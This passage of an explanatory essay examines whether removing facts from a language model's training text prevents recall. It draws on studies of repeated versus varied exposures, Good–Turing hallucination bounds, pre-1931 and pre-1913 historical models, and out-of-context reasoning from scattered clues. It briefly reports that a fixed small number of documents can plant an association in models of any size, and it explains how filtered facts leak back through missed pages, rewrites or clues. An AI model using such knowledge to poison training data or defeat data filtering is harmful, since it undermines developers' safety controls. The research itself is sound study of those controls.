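Extra exposures don't always help if they all use the same words. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in an earlier part of *Physics of Language Models*, trained a network with 124 million parameters on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of these people and tested it on the other half. When each person had a single biography, which the network saw 540 times, it could reproduce the text almost perfectly but correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions. When each person had five biographies, with different wording and sentence order, it correctly answered 96.6%.

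A network with 682 million parameters still failed on almost all the questions after seeing each biography 1,350 times in the same wording. Rewording each biography five times while keeping the order of the sentences raised accuracy to 41%, and shuffling the sentences five times without rewording them raised it to 70%.

To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read each person's details from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer's name, when accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The network had linked the employer to the whole preceding string of dates, places and universities, so the person's name, which is all a question supplies, wasn't enough to retrieve it. The network did better on birth dates, answering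 33% of questions correctly, because the birth date always came right after the name.

With five varied biographies, the classifiers could identify nearly every detail as soon as the name had appeared. This makes sense in terms of code length, because variety favors linking the employer to the name. That link helps predict the text in all five biographies, while a link between the employer and one wording helps only where that wording appears.

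Hundreds of exposures can fail to produce recall if the wording never changes. The networks went through the biographies hundreds of times in both cases, so the jump from 9.7% to 96.6% doesn't show that five exposures are enough. Such a failure to recall is less likely outside the laboratory, because a web corpus is full of questions and answers. Including questions about half of the people in pretraining, rather than only afterwards, raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6% even when each person had only one biography.

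Allen-Zhu and Li also found that rewriting some people's biographies improved answers about people whose biographies were not rewritten. A model seems to learn a general way of attaching facts to names from well-documented people, which it can then apply to obscure ones. A varied corpus may therefore help a model recall the organist's birth date even if both genealogy pages use the same sentence.

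Rewriting a text in many ways doesn't use up extra capacity. In their later experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li compared showing a model one text 1,000 times with showing it 1,000 versions of the text once each. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter in both cases. They stored slightly less with the repeated text, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to capacity being taken up by its sentence structure.

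### Explanations and examples

The same information can appear in different formats as well as different wordings. For example, people explain scientific papers in blogs, textbooks and answers to questions. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, call such texts auxiliary views. They had language models write a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers from each of 36 recent scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports. They then continued training OLMo-2 models on different mixtures of these texts, keeping the total number of relevant tokens the same.

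In a version of the experiment that closely followed OLMo-2's original pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter model initially answered 34.3% of the factual multiple-choice questions correctly. It scored 37.2% after training on repeated copies of the documents, 37.5% when nine paraphrases of each document were added, and 42.3% after training on auxiliary views alone. On questions that required combining several statements, it scored 42.1% with repeated copies and 50.9% with auxiliary views. The auxiliary views led to higher scores even though they contained the answers' exact phrases less often than the original documents did.

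These gains are modest and depend on how one measures learning. The model that saw only auxiliary views gave the exact words of the originals a lower probability than the model that saw only copies did. In the main experiments, the advantage was almost absent in models with 1 billion parameters, appeared at 7 billion and kept growing up to 32 billion. Paraphrases helped only with smaller batches, and Lee and colleagues suggest that this explains why earlier studies disagreed about their value.

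It is also unclear how far these results apply to birth dates. A blogger can explain a paper's argument or a court's reasoning, but there is little to explain about a birth date such as 14 March 1837. A textbook chapter based on the organist's page might leave the date out. Auxiliary views seem more likely to help a model learn a technical procedure, because its steps have reasons a writer can explain.

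O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, studied single facts in models that had already finished pretraining. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters on invented statements, such as the claim that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They either repeated each statement in two fixed formats or trained on 24 varied examples, including paraphrases, questions and consequences of the fact.

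Models trained on repeated statements could often state a fact without being able to use it. For example, when asked whether a vessel made of Zorvathine could hold liquid nitrogen, a model might repeat the material's melting behaviour but fail to conclude that the vessel would melt. These models' answers contained the relevant fact 26 to 28 percentage points more often than they were correct. For models trained on varied examples, the gap was 3 to 4 points. Longer training on the repeated statements did not consistently improve results on questions that required using the fact.

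The difference was larger when the models learned twenty facts in succession. After the last one, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on repeated statements answered 1% of the questions about the earlier nineteen correctly, compared with 46% for a model trained on varied examples. In a separate experiment, retention of an earlier fact depended on how the model learned the later ones, regardless of how it had learned the earlier fact. Its accuracy on the earlier fact was about 45% if ten later facts came with varied examples and about 8% if they came as repeated statements. Varied examples seem to help partly because learning new facts from them disrupts old ones less.

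A model could also answer wrongly and still retain part of the fact. When a model failed every question about a repeated statement after training on the twentieth fact, the statement typically kept 69% of the probability increase from its original training. O'Neill and colleagues fine-tuned models on one fact at a time, and most of the facts contradicted what the models already knew, so the percentages probably don't apply to pretraining. But a developer who tests a filtered model with a few questions could miss a fact that the model has partly learned.

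### Rewritten corpora and missed pages

Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers use small language models to rewrite rare but important training text. This would give a fact more exposures without anyone publishing another page about it. If a filter misses m pages that state a fact, and the corpus contains v versions of each page including the original, the fact has m × v exposures. To keep the model from recalling it, the filter needs

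m × v < T

where T is the exposure threshold. Suppose that T is 40, which lies within the range of 10 to 100 exposures over which recall rose in Lu and Zhang's web text. Without rewriting, the filter could miss 39 pages. With five versions of each page it could miss only 7, and with forty versions, as many as Allen-Zhu and Li generated for some of their biographies, a single missed page would be enough. A larger model lowers T as well. If T fell to 20, the filter could miss 19 pages without rewriting and only 3 with five versions.

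This calculation counts every version as a full exposure. A version that omits the fact or gets it wrong should count for less, while one that states it in a new way may count for more than another copy. Li's comparison over time is another reason for caution. If developers had already been rewriting obscure pages on a large scale, and this worked as well as it does with invented biographies, we might expect newer models of a given size to know more obscure facts, but the comparison shows that so far they hardly do. Developers could still start at any time, and a filter that was good enough for the original corpus might then fail.

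A filter that runs only before the rewriting cannot catch the rewritten versions of a page it missed. If it runs again afterwards and catches 95% of forty versions, about two remain. In practice more may get through, because whatever made the filter miss the original page, such as an unusual name for a chemical, may also appear in every version.

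## What leaving out an arbitrary fact guarantees

Now suppose the filter removes both genealogy pages and every other statement of the organist's birth date from the corpus. According to premise 4, a model trained on the remaining text cannot learn the date unless it can compute it. This premise is strongest for arbitrary facts.

### Bits that reasoning cannot supply

Suppose the remaining text gives the organist's year of birth, 1837, but no clue to the day. If the organist had been born on 2 June instead of 14 March, the remaining text would be the same, so training would produce the same model and the model would give the same answer. Any date it names therefore has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, if we ignore the slight unevenness of births over the year. The model minimises its expected loss by giving every day a probability of 1/365, which results in a loss of about 8.5 bits each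 time the date comes up.

The same argument works in terms of conditional complexity. If the corpus contains no information about a string x, then K(x | corpus) is about as large as K(x), because the corpus doesn't shorten the program that prints x. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* defines the mutual information between individual objects as this difference, apart from a technical refinement. Kolmogorov illustrated the idea with a map, which contains a good deal of information about a region, although the fine structure of its paper and ink has no relation to the fine structure of the ground.

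A list of 1,000 missing birthdays therefore takes about 8,500 bits to specify, with or without the corpus. Training computes parameters from the corpus, and answering a question computes text from the parameters and the prompt. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) includes a proof that deterministic computation can't increase the information one object contains about another by more than a constant. Random choices, such as the order of the training batches, can add information only by luck, and *Algorithmic Statistics* puts the probability of gaining d bits this way at no more than about 2^(−d). For the 8.5 bits of one birthday, that limit is again roughly 1 in 365.

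A model asked for all 1,000 birthdays should get about three right by chance. The probability of guessing ten or more correctly is less than one in a thousand, so a score of ten would be good evidence that some of the dates, or clues to them, were still in the text.

Reasoning for longer doesn't help the model find the birthday, since reasoning is more computation on the same information. It does help when the text already determines the answer, as with a pendulum's period. If someone told the model after each guess whether it was right, it would find the birthday after 183 guesses on average, but the missing information would come from that person.

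### Estimating what the text leaves out

A model that lacks a fact often invents a plausible falsehood, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

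In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower limit on how often calibrated models hallucinate. The limit depends on how much the training text leaves out, which we can estimate from the text itself using a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten statements of birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Darwin's, and the other three give a baker's, a miller's and a teacher's. Three of the ten statements appear exactly once, so the Good–Turing estimate is that the next statement from the same source has a 30% chance of giving a birthday that isn't in the corpus.

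We can see why this works by setting aside each of the ten statements in turn and checking whether the other nine include it. They include every statement about Einstein and Darwin, but none of those about the baker, the miller and the teacher. So the statement set aside is new relative to the rest three times out of ten. The estimate is crude with only ten statements, but its error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of statements, whatever the distribution of facts.

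Kalai and Vempala use the term "monofact" for a fact that appears exactly once. The monofact rate is the number of monofacts divided by the number of statements.

### Why a calibrated model invents facts

The limit applies to calibrated models. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain. Kalai and Vempala extend this to the statements a language model generates. If we group all the statements to which the model gives the same probability, that probability should match their average probability in the source of the training text.

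In the example, the source gives about 30% of its probability to birthdays that the corpus lacks. A calibrated model must therefore give about 30% of its own probability to statements it has never seen. But it can't tell which of these are true, and there are far more false birthdays than true ones. Nearly all of the 30% goes to false statements. With a probability of at least 99%,

hallucination rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

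where miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, F is the number of true statements, H is the number of possible false ones, and n is the number of training documents. For a million documents, the last term is 0.007. The limit can't be much higher in general, because Kalai and Vempala also construct a calibrated model whose hallucination rate is no more than the monofact rate.

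The monofact rate only estimates how much is missing from the training data. The result does not prove that models get monofacts wrong, because the model in Kalai and Vempala's construction retains every fact that appears in its training data even once. Real models fail to retain many facts that appear only a few times, which is an additional source of error.

One step in the proof shows, without requiring calibration, that the total probability a model gives to unseen true statements is, on average, at most the probability, given the training text, that the most plausible unseen statement is true. If all the unseen statements were about missing birthdays like the organist's, the limit would be 1/365. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, point out that under the theorem's assumptions this limit rules out discovery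 for any learning algorithm.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that giving up calibration doesn't solve the problem. A model that spreads its probability over many unseen statements gives most of it to false ones, and a model that concentrates it on a few almost certainly picks the wrong ones. If there are a thousand times as many unseen statements as there can be true ones, then there is at least a 90% chance that at least 99% of the probability the model gives to unseen statements goes to false ones. Under these assumptions, a model can avoid hallucination entirely only by never going beyond the training statements.

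Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory on very simple models that predict each item in a film record, such as the director or the year, from the item before it. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50%. The limit allows hallucination to rise less than monofacts here because miscalibration rose too. Miao and Kearns also made models overconfident about facts in the training data by repeating as little as 5% of the examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, but gave the models no more information about the missing facts.

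### Questions and "I don't know"

In the 2024 theorem, the model generates statements without a prompt and has no way to decline. Kalai and colleagues add both prompts and the answer "I don't know". In their setting, each question has one correct answer, drawn at random and independently of all the others. The training text contains N examples, some of which may give "I don't know" as the answer. The singleton rate is the number of questions that appear with a real answer exactly once, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%,

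error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/W − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where W is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has, and δ measures miscalibration. For birthdays, W is 364. If the singleton rate is 20%, N is 100 million and δ is zero, the error rate is at least 18%. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 8%.

The proof turns any language model into a classifier that accepts an answer if the model gives it a probability above some threshold. Kalai and colleagues show that the model's error rate when generating answers is at least about twice the classifier's error rate, minus small corrections. A classifier can learn to recognise misspellings, but it can only guess whether a birthday is correct if that birthday is missing from the training text.

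Training to predict text tends to make δ small. If a model gave too much or too little total probability to the answers above the threshold, rescaling these probabilities would lower its loss. Later training can change this, and Kalai and colleagues emphasise that hallucination is inevitable only for models that have had no training after pretraining. A system that looks up answers to a fixed set of questions and responds "I don't know" to all others would never hallucinate.

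Many models guess anyway, which Kalai and colleagues attribute to how researchers grade them. Most of the benchmarks they examined give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random then earns 1/365 of a point on average, slightly more than admitting ignorance. If graders subtracted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would lose almost a point on average.

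A confident answer is not evidence that a model has learned a fact. A model that gives a false birthday lacks the true date, as does one that declines to answer. To test whether leaving facts out of the training data kept a model from learning them, we should therefore count its correct answers and compare the total with what chance would produce.

### Facts with a pattern

These theorems rest on simplifying assumptions. In the 2024 version, each document states at most one fact, the training text contains no errors, and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. The last assumption, which Kalai and Vempala call the most important, is that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true, given the training text. They also prove a weaker result that allows limited differences in likelihood. The 2025 version gets a similar effect by drawing each answer independently at random. In both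 cases, the facts have no pattern that a model could learn.

The theorems therefore don't establish that leaving out a fact keeps a model from knowing it when the fact follows a pattern. A model can judge that 17 is less than 252,395 without having seen those two numbers together. Kalai and Vempala also exclude the lunches of people who eat the same thing in the same place every day, since a few examples are enough to predict the rest.

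Uzunoglu and colleagues extend the theory to cases between these extremes, where the training text makes some unseen statements more plausible than others without settling whether they are true. If the unseen statements that a model produces have an average probability γ of being true, the expected ratio of true to false ones is

γ / (1 − γ)

For the organist's birthday, γ is 1/365, so we should expect one correct date for every 364 wrong ones. For the nationality of someone named Kowalczyk, where guessing "Polish" is right 90% of the time, we should expect nine correct answers for every wrong one. Leaving both facts out of the corpus should therefore protect the birthday much better than the nationality.

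Uzunoglu and colleagues trained two open models on a database of materials and tested them on formulas that first appeared in a later version. The models received the chemical elements, the desired properties and a description of the crystal structure with the composition removed. They produced some of the new formulas exactly, though they may have seen some of these before, because a formula can appear in a scientific paper before it reaches the database. The models did better when more of the training examples came from combinations of elements that appeared only once, even when the total number of combinations stayed the same. Seeing many different rare facts therefore helped them predict others. Learning the birthdays of unrelated people should not help in this way, because one person's birthday gives no information about another's.

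### Removing the documents and training again

Kandpal and colleagues tested omission directly. They grouped trivia questions by the number of relevant documents in C4, a large collection of English web pages (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on). They picked 100 questions from each group and deleted every document they had matched to those questions. Then they trained one 4.8-billion-parameter model on the full C4 and another on what remained, and compared the two models' answers.

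The model trained on the reduced corpus was much less accurate than the original model on questions that had many relevant documents before the removal. The difference was small on questions that had few, because the original model had also failed to answer most of those.

The drop on well-documented questions supports premise 4. The test was fairly demanding, since trivia answers are often partly predictable and the matching method probably left some relevant documents in place. But the deletions removed about 30% of C4, so the reduced model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general. Kandpal and colleagues respond by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but separating the effect of deletion from that of shorter training would take a comparison with questions whose documents remained. Still, a slight general decline is unlikely to explain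 a large drop concentrated on the best-documented questions.

The rare questions most resemble a question about the organist's birthday, and for them the experiment mainly shows that there was little knowledge to remove. If a developer filters out a rare fact and the model can't recall it, the fact may have appeared too few times for the model to learn it even without filtering. The right comparison is with a model of the same size trained on the unfiltered text. Larger models recall more rare facts, so filtering can make more difference to them.

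The experiment also shows that leaving out a fact means deleting more text when the fact is mentioned often. Leaving out the answers to a few hundred questions required deleting almost a third of the corpus, presumably because pairs of famous names appear together in a huge number of documents, many of them irrelevant to the question. Leaving out a fact that appears on only two genealogy pages would remove almost nothing else.

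*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) used a cleaner design. It randomly assigned biographies, book passages and test questions to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times in the training text of models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, so the omitted items differ from the others only by chance. On most test sets, models trained on some of the questions did no better on the omitted ones than models trained on none. They did slightly better on PopQA, a set of questions about long-tail facts, and in some settings on one other test set. PopQA is about the real world, so ordinary web pages may have stated some of the omitted facts in other words.

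### Where the guarantee stops

The 1 in 365 chance applies to recall, when the model has to produce the birthday itself. A multiple-choice question with four options supplies about 6.5 of the 8.5 missing bits, so a model with no information about the day picks the right one a quarter of the time. It can do better if the wrong options are implausible. If the prompt includes the whole genealogy page, the model only has to read the date.

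A model may also recognise a fact it can't recall. Wei and colleagues tried to extract personal details about invented people whose biographies were in their models' training text. When the prompt contained most of a person's other details, the larger model trained on 100 billion tokens was close to 100% accurate after only 16 copies of a biography. When the prompt contained only the person's name, accuracy was much lower. So a model that can't give the organist's birthday from the name alone may still have seen the date in training.

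The guarantee also covers only one fact at a time, whereas there may be several ways to gain a capability. Suppose someone wants to know how old the organist was on taking up the post. The birth date would help, but so would a newspaper notice or a census return that gives an age. If any one of five pieces of information would be enough, and a filter has an independent 90% chance of completely removing each one, it removes all five only 59% of the time. If the task needs all five, removing any one blocks it, and the filter misses all five only once in 100,000 times. Many technical tasks can be done by several methods that each need several details, so both cases apply. Someone may also be able to find a missing technical detail by experiment, which is not possible with a birthday.

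Finally, the proof requires the omission to be complete. If one genealogy page with the date remains, the date's complexity given the corpus and the organist's name falls from 8.5 bits to almost nothing, because a short program can search for the name and copy the date beside it. Whether the model learns the date then depends on premise 3, which only describes what models usually do. Wei and colleagues found that a single copy of a test question was enough to raise accuracy on PopQA and two other tests in models trained on 100 billion tokens. Even if the corpus never states the date directly, clues in the rest of the text can reduce the 8.5 bits. For this proof, the corpus includes everything the model trains on after pretraining, so practice questions that mention the organist's birthday would also undo the omission.

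## How an omitted fact can be recovered from the text that remains

Leaving the organist's birthday out of the corpus prevents its recovery only if K(birthday | remaining text) stays near 8.5 bits. This value falls almost to zero if a page stating the date was missed, and clues on other pages can lower it partway. It also falls almost to zero if the date can be calculated from other facts in the text, but a model has to do the calculation before it knows the date.

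### Missed mentions

Suppose a corpus contains 50,000 statements of some fact and a filter removes 99.9% of them. That leaves 50, which is within the range over which recall rose in Lu and Zhang's web text. At twenty tokens each, those statements make up one ten-billionth of a ten-trillion-token corpus, but the model still trains on all of them. If the developer collects ten times as much text of the same sort and runs the same filter, 500 statements remain, although their share of the corpus hasn't changed.

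The number of mentions matters more than their share of the corpus because training on the rest of the corpus doesn't directly counteract the fifty sentences. A page about bridge-building doesn't mention the organist, so training on it changes what the model has stored under the organist's name only incidentally. Those incidental changes add up, and because of the fading that Chang and colleagues measured, fifty mentions have somewhat less effect when spread over a longer run. But developers usually train larger models on longer runs, and larger models learn more from each exposure. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a roughly constant number of documents can plant an association in a model of any size.

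The same filter works much better on a fact as rare as the organist's birthday. If it has an independent 0.1% chance of missing each of the two genealogy pages, there is a 0.2% chance that at least one remains. The model would probably learn nothing from one remaining page unless someone had rewritten it into multiple versions.

GPT-2 learned some French from the small amount left in its training data. OpenAI had removed web pages that weren't in English, but Radford, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019) that about 10 megabytes of French remained in 40 gigabytes of text. That is one part in four thousand, but still well over a million words. GPT-2 could translate French into English, though far less well than systems built for the purpose, and it was even worse at translating into French. French is a favourable case because every remaining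 sentence is another exposure to the same grammar and common words, whereas a million words of miscellaneous French would rarely repeat any one obscure fact.

### Models that should know nothing after a certain year

Some researchers try to keep models ignorant of everything after a chosen date by training them only on earlier text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. The team also built a classifier to detect anachronistic phrases and used it to discard suspicious documents. Talkie still knew about Franklin D. Roosevelt's presidency, which began in 1933, and knew some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

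Later text can get into such a corpus when a library catalogue gives the wrong date or when an old book contains newer material. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* (2026) gives the example of a book from 1925 with a preface from a 1960 edition. Transcription is another route. Levine and colleagues found that modern systems for reading scanned pages are more accurate than older ones but tend to insert modern facts that aren't on the page. Training after pretraining can leak too. They used Claude models to grade Talkie's answers and to hold practice conversations with it, and they accept that this shaped its behaviour anachronistically. (An earlier version with 7 billion parameters came out of this stage speaking in listicles.)

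The leaked knowledge was patchy. Asked about 1936, Talkie named Roosevelt as president and listed several New Deal laws, but it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act and the Emergency Banking Act to 1935, although both passed in 1933. The Decoder reports that when asked whether a second world war was coming, Talkie answered that this was unlikely. A developer who asked only that question would have concluded that the filter had worked.

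Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, traced two leaks of later information to their likely sources. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.2 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text meant to end in 1913. They had removed library stamps, web addresses and publishers' notices from the scans, but one version of the model still learned that the Civil Rights Act of 1964 had abolished segregation in the United States. The probable source is a volume of the *Journal of the House of Representatives*, a series that began in 1789. The catalogue dated every volume in a series by the year of the first, so volumes from the 1960s passed a filter that checked only that year.

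TypewriterLM also correctly gave 1918 as the year Czechoslovakia became a republic. The likely source is a volume of *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. That volume gives the date as 18 October 1918, but the model answered 27 November. Talkie similarly named the right laws but got some of their years wrong. A model can thus learn the outline of an event from a surviving page without learning its exact details.

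To measure leakage more broadly, Luo and colleagues asked the historical models about 1,744 events between 1700 and 2025. Each question described an event, and the model had to give the year and a true fact that wasn't in the description. The conversational version of Talkie did both for 34.5% of events before its cutoff and for none of the 1,025 after it. Without the year requirement, the figures were 53.3% and 0.9%, or about nine later events. The best version of TypewriterLM gave a full answer about one event after its cutoff, but this low leak rate is less impressive because it did so for only 6.2% of earlier events.

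A test for leaks that uses only the raw model may miss much of what the model has learned. Before Talkie had any conversational training, it gave full answers for only 2.9% of the earlier events. It probably already had most of its knowledge by then, since most of the later training was about following instructions.

These leak rates probably overstate the risk for rare facts. The events come from Wikipedia's timelines, and the researchers kept only those that a modern model could describe. Later documents mention such events often, so a few stray volumes are enough to leak them, but those volumes are unlikely to mention any particular organist.

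Luo and colleagues also examined the omission using loss, measured as the number of bits the models needed for each byte of an event's description. The raw version of Talkie averaged 1.14 bits per byte for events before the cutoff and 1.61 for events after it, so a 100-byte description of a later event took about 47 more bits. Some of this increase comes from unfamiliar modern words rather than the events themselves. Because an average can also hide individual leaks, the researchers asked questions as well.

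### A zodiac sign and a Tuesday

Suppose the filter has removed every statement of the organist's birthday but left a memoir's remark that the organist was a Pisces. The twelve signs divide the year into nearly equal parts, so the sign supplies log₂ 12, or about 3.6, of the 8.5 missing bits. The other 4.9 bits are needed to pick out one of the thirty days from 19 February to 20 March. A model that has learned the sign has a 1 in 30 chance of guessing the day, instead of 1 in 365. If the corpus included the signs of all 1,000 people on the earlier list, the model should get about 33 birthdays right, compared with three by luck.

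Overlapping clues supply less than the sum of their bits. The month of birth, like the star sign, is worth about 3.6 bits. But knowing that the organist was a Pisces born in March narrows the birthday to the first twenty days of March, so the two clues together supply only 4.2 bits.

The day of the week adds information about the birth date that overlaps very little with what the zodiac sign provides. The organist was born on a Tuesday, and the thirty days of Pisces in 1837 contained four Tuesdays, so knowing both the sign and the weekday leaves four possible dates, or 2 bits of uncertainty. If a neighbour's letter then shows that the mother was still pregnant on 8 March, only 14 March is left. Because none of these pages states the date, a filter that searches for it will keep them all.

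A language model can easily combine the clues if all three pages are in the prompt. If it instead saw them months apart during training, it has to do out-of-context reasoning, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that were in its training data but aren't in the prompt.

### The unknown city

A developer might delete every statement of a dangerous fact from the training text and still leave hints to it in many documents. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could recover a fact from such hints. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on examples that each contained a small amount of evidence about something hidden. They then asked the models about it directly, with no examples in the prompt and no chance to write out any reasoning.

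In the best-known task, the examples gave distances and compass directions between "City 50337" and cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. City 50337 was Paris, but that fact appeared in none of the examples. The fine-tuned model could still name Paris, place it in France and answer questions about its food. The researchers used five hidden cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos), and GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time on average.

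| Task | What the examples contained | What the model had to infer | Result with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | Distances and directions to known cities | The hidden city | Right 56% of the time |
| Coins | Single tosses of biased coins | Each coin's bias | Low accuracy, but a usable signal in the probabilities |
| Functions | Single inputs and outputs of a function with a meaningless name | The function's definition | Right for most simple functions, weak on more complex ones |
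| Mixture of functions | Inputs and outputs of two functions, with no names | Which two of five functions | Poor, though better than the baseline |
| Parity learning | Whether the sum of several hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even | Each hidden value | Average probability of 80% on the right value |

The coin task shows how much evidence a model can combine. It takes at least 122 tosses to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. The models often picked the wrong bias when asked. But models trained on the 80% coin gave the answer "80%" a higher probability than models trained on the 70% coin did, which let the researchers classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models correctly.

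The same documents helped less when Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of them in the prompt, again without letting the model write out its reasoning. They conclude that the fine-tuned models probably worked out the hidden facts during training, and didn't just recall examples and combine them when asked.

The city's name has very low conditional complexity given the distances, because three exact distances fix a point on the globe and a short program with a map can then find the name. The model had 5,045 examples for each city. The researchers had added noise to the distances and didn't look for the smallest number of examples that would work, but the gap between what the data determine and what a model infers from them is probably large.

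That gap protects the organist. A model has to store the three clues before it can combine them, and the memoir, the page with the weekday and the neighbour's letter might each appear only once, so premise 3 applies to each clue as much as to the date itself. An omitted fact is easier to recover when it affects many documents, as the location of Paris affects every travel time and shipping route that involves the city. The same would be true of a property of a widely used chemical.

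An omitted fact is also easier to recover if it is a rule. In the functions task, the models could work out an input from an output, although they had been trained only to work out outputs from inputs. Earlier work on the "reversal curse" had found that models trained on a relation in one direction often can't recall it in the other. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that the functions were different because they were simple and the models already knew how to invert functions. That knowledge doesn't help a model recover an arbitrary link between a name and a date.

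In *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans fine-tuned models on pairs of invented facts in separate documents, such as who someone's spouse is and where that spouse was born. The models did no better than chance at combining the two facts without writing out intermediate steps. They could combine them if they reasoned in writing, or if one of the facts was already familiar from pretraining. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning, but only if they have lots of training data* (2025), Yao, Du and colleagues trained small models from scratch on chains of two, three and four facts. These models learned to combine facts without written steps, but the amount of data they needed grew exponentially with the number of steps in the chain.

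These limits mostly concern reasoning that isn't written out. A model that can recall each clue separately and has time to reason in writing can use the clues as if they were in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to piece together anything dangerous in this way, because realistic cases would need much more complex inferences. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they tried with both, and models have improved a great deal since.

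### Facts that follow from rules

A fact that looks arbitrary can follow from one remark in a text and a general rule. Suppose a family letter doesn't give an organist's date of birth but mentions that the organist was twelve days old on Easter Sunday, 1837. Encyclopedias explain that Easter falls on the first Sunday after the first full moon on or after 21 March, with the full moon dated by the church's own tables. In 1837 Easter was on 26 March, so the organist was born on 14 March.

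Kolmogorov complexity treats such a fact as free, however long the calculation takes. A measure that Leonid Levin proposed in the 1970s also charges for time:

Kt(x | y) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t, over programs p that print x from y in t steps

where |p| is the length of the program in bits. A calculation of a million steps adds only 20 bits, so time is cheap for anyone who knows which program to run. Without that knowledge, a learner has to search, and a blind search takes roughly 2^Kt steps. The Easter rule is in the text, so a model has almost nothing to search for. If a model instead had to find an unknown law that takes 300 bits to write down, trying programs one by one would be hopeless, and it would need some insight into where to look.

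Zahavy (2026) makes a related distinction in *LLMs can't jump*. Zahavy accepts that a current language model could plausibly derive the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's premises, but argues that it couldn't have arrived at those premises, because there was too little data in Einstein's time for anyone to find them by generalising from observations.

Code length is one reason to expect this difficulty. One of the few relevant observations before 1911 was that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts. A model trained on text from that period could store the discrepancy as an exception in a dozen or so bits, so lowering the loss would give it hardly any reason to develop a new theory of gravity.

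Zahavy's argument rests mainly on one discovery, and it only weakly supports the stronger claim that language models are structurally incapable of such a step. It also gives little reassurance to someone who wants to keep a technical detail from a model, because if the premises are in ordinary textbooks, the model only has to do the part that Zahavy concedes it can do.

### What historical models have worked out

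Historical models seem well suited to testing derivation, because we know which discoveries came after their cutoff. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed training a model on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it finds general relativity.

Zhang (2026) describes an early attempt in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a newspaper summary of a *Nature* feature. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900. He then gave it observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a person in an elevator. The model once proposed that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. It didn't develop the idea, and most of its answers failed. It often imitated the language of old physics texts without understanding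 how the phenomena were related.

Talkie's developers, Levine and colleagues, gave historical models of several sizes an easier test, which was to write short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. The prompt included a few working programs as examples, and each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The historical models improved slowly with size but did far worse than models of the same design trained on the modern web. All their correct programs were single lines or small changes to the examples. For one problem, the prompt contained a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and Talkie wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus.

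That is a real but tiny derivation. Nothing written before 1931 contains Python, and a model couldn't derive Python's notation because it is a matter of convention. The model got the notation from the examples and the idea that subtraction undoes addition from the old text.

In another experiment that Zhang reports, the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues trained a model on simulated planetary systems that all obeyed Newton's law of gravity. The model learned something about the orbits but produced a different incorrect law of gravity for each system. A single correct law would have given a shorter code for all the systems together. So training doesn't always find a general rule, even when that rule is the best compression of the data.

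These failures are weak evidence about what stronger models can derive, because a model that has trouble with school science would be unlikely to discover relativity even if a better model easily could. Luo and colleagues tested several historical models on the harder half of a set of multiple-choice school science questions. GPT-1900, a 3.3-billion-parameter model that Hla also released, answered 23.9% correctly, which is about chance for four options. TypewriterLM answered 27.9% correctly and Talkie 35.6%, while Qwen3-4B, a modern model with less than a third of Talkie's parameters, answered 51.6%. Some of the gap may come from the questions' modern wording.

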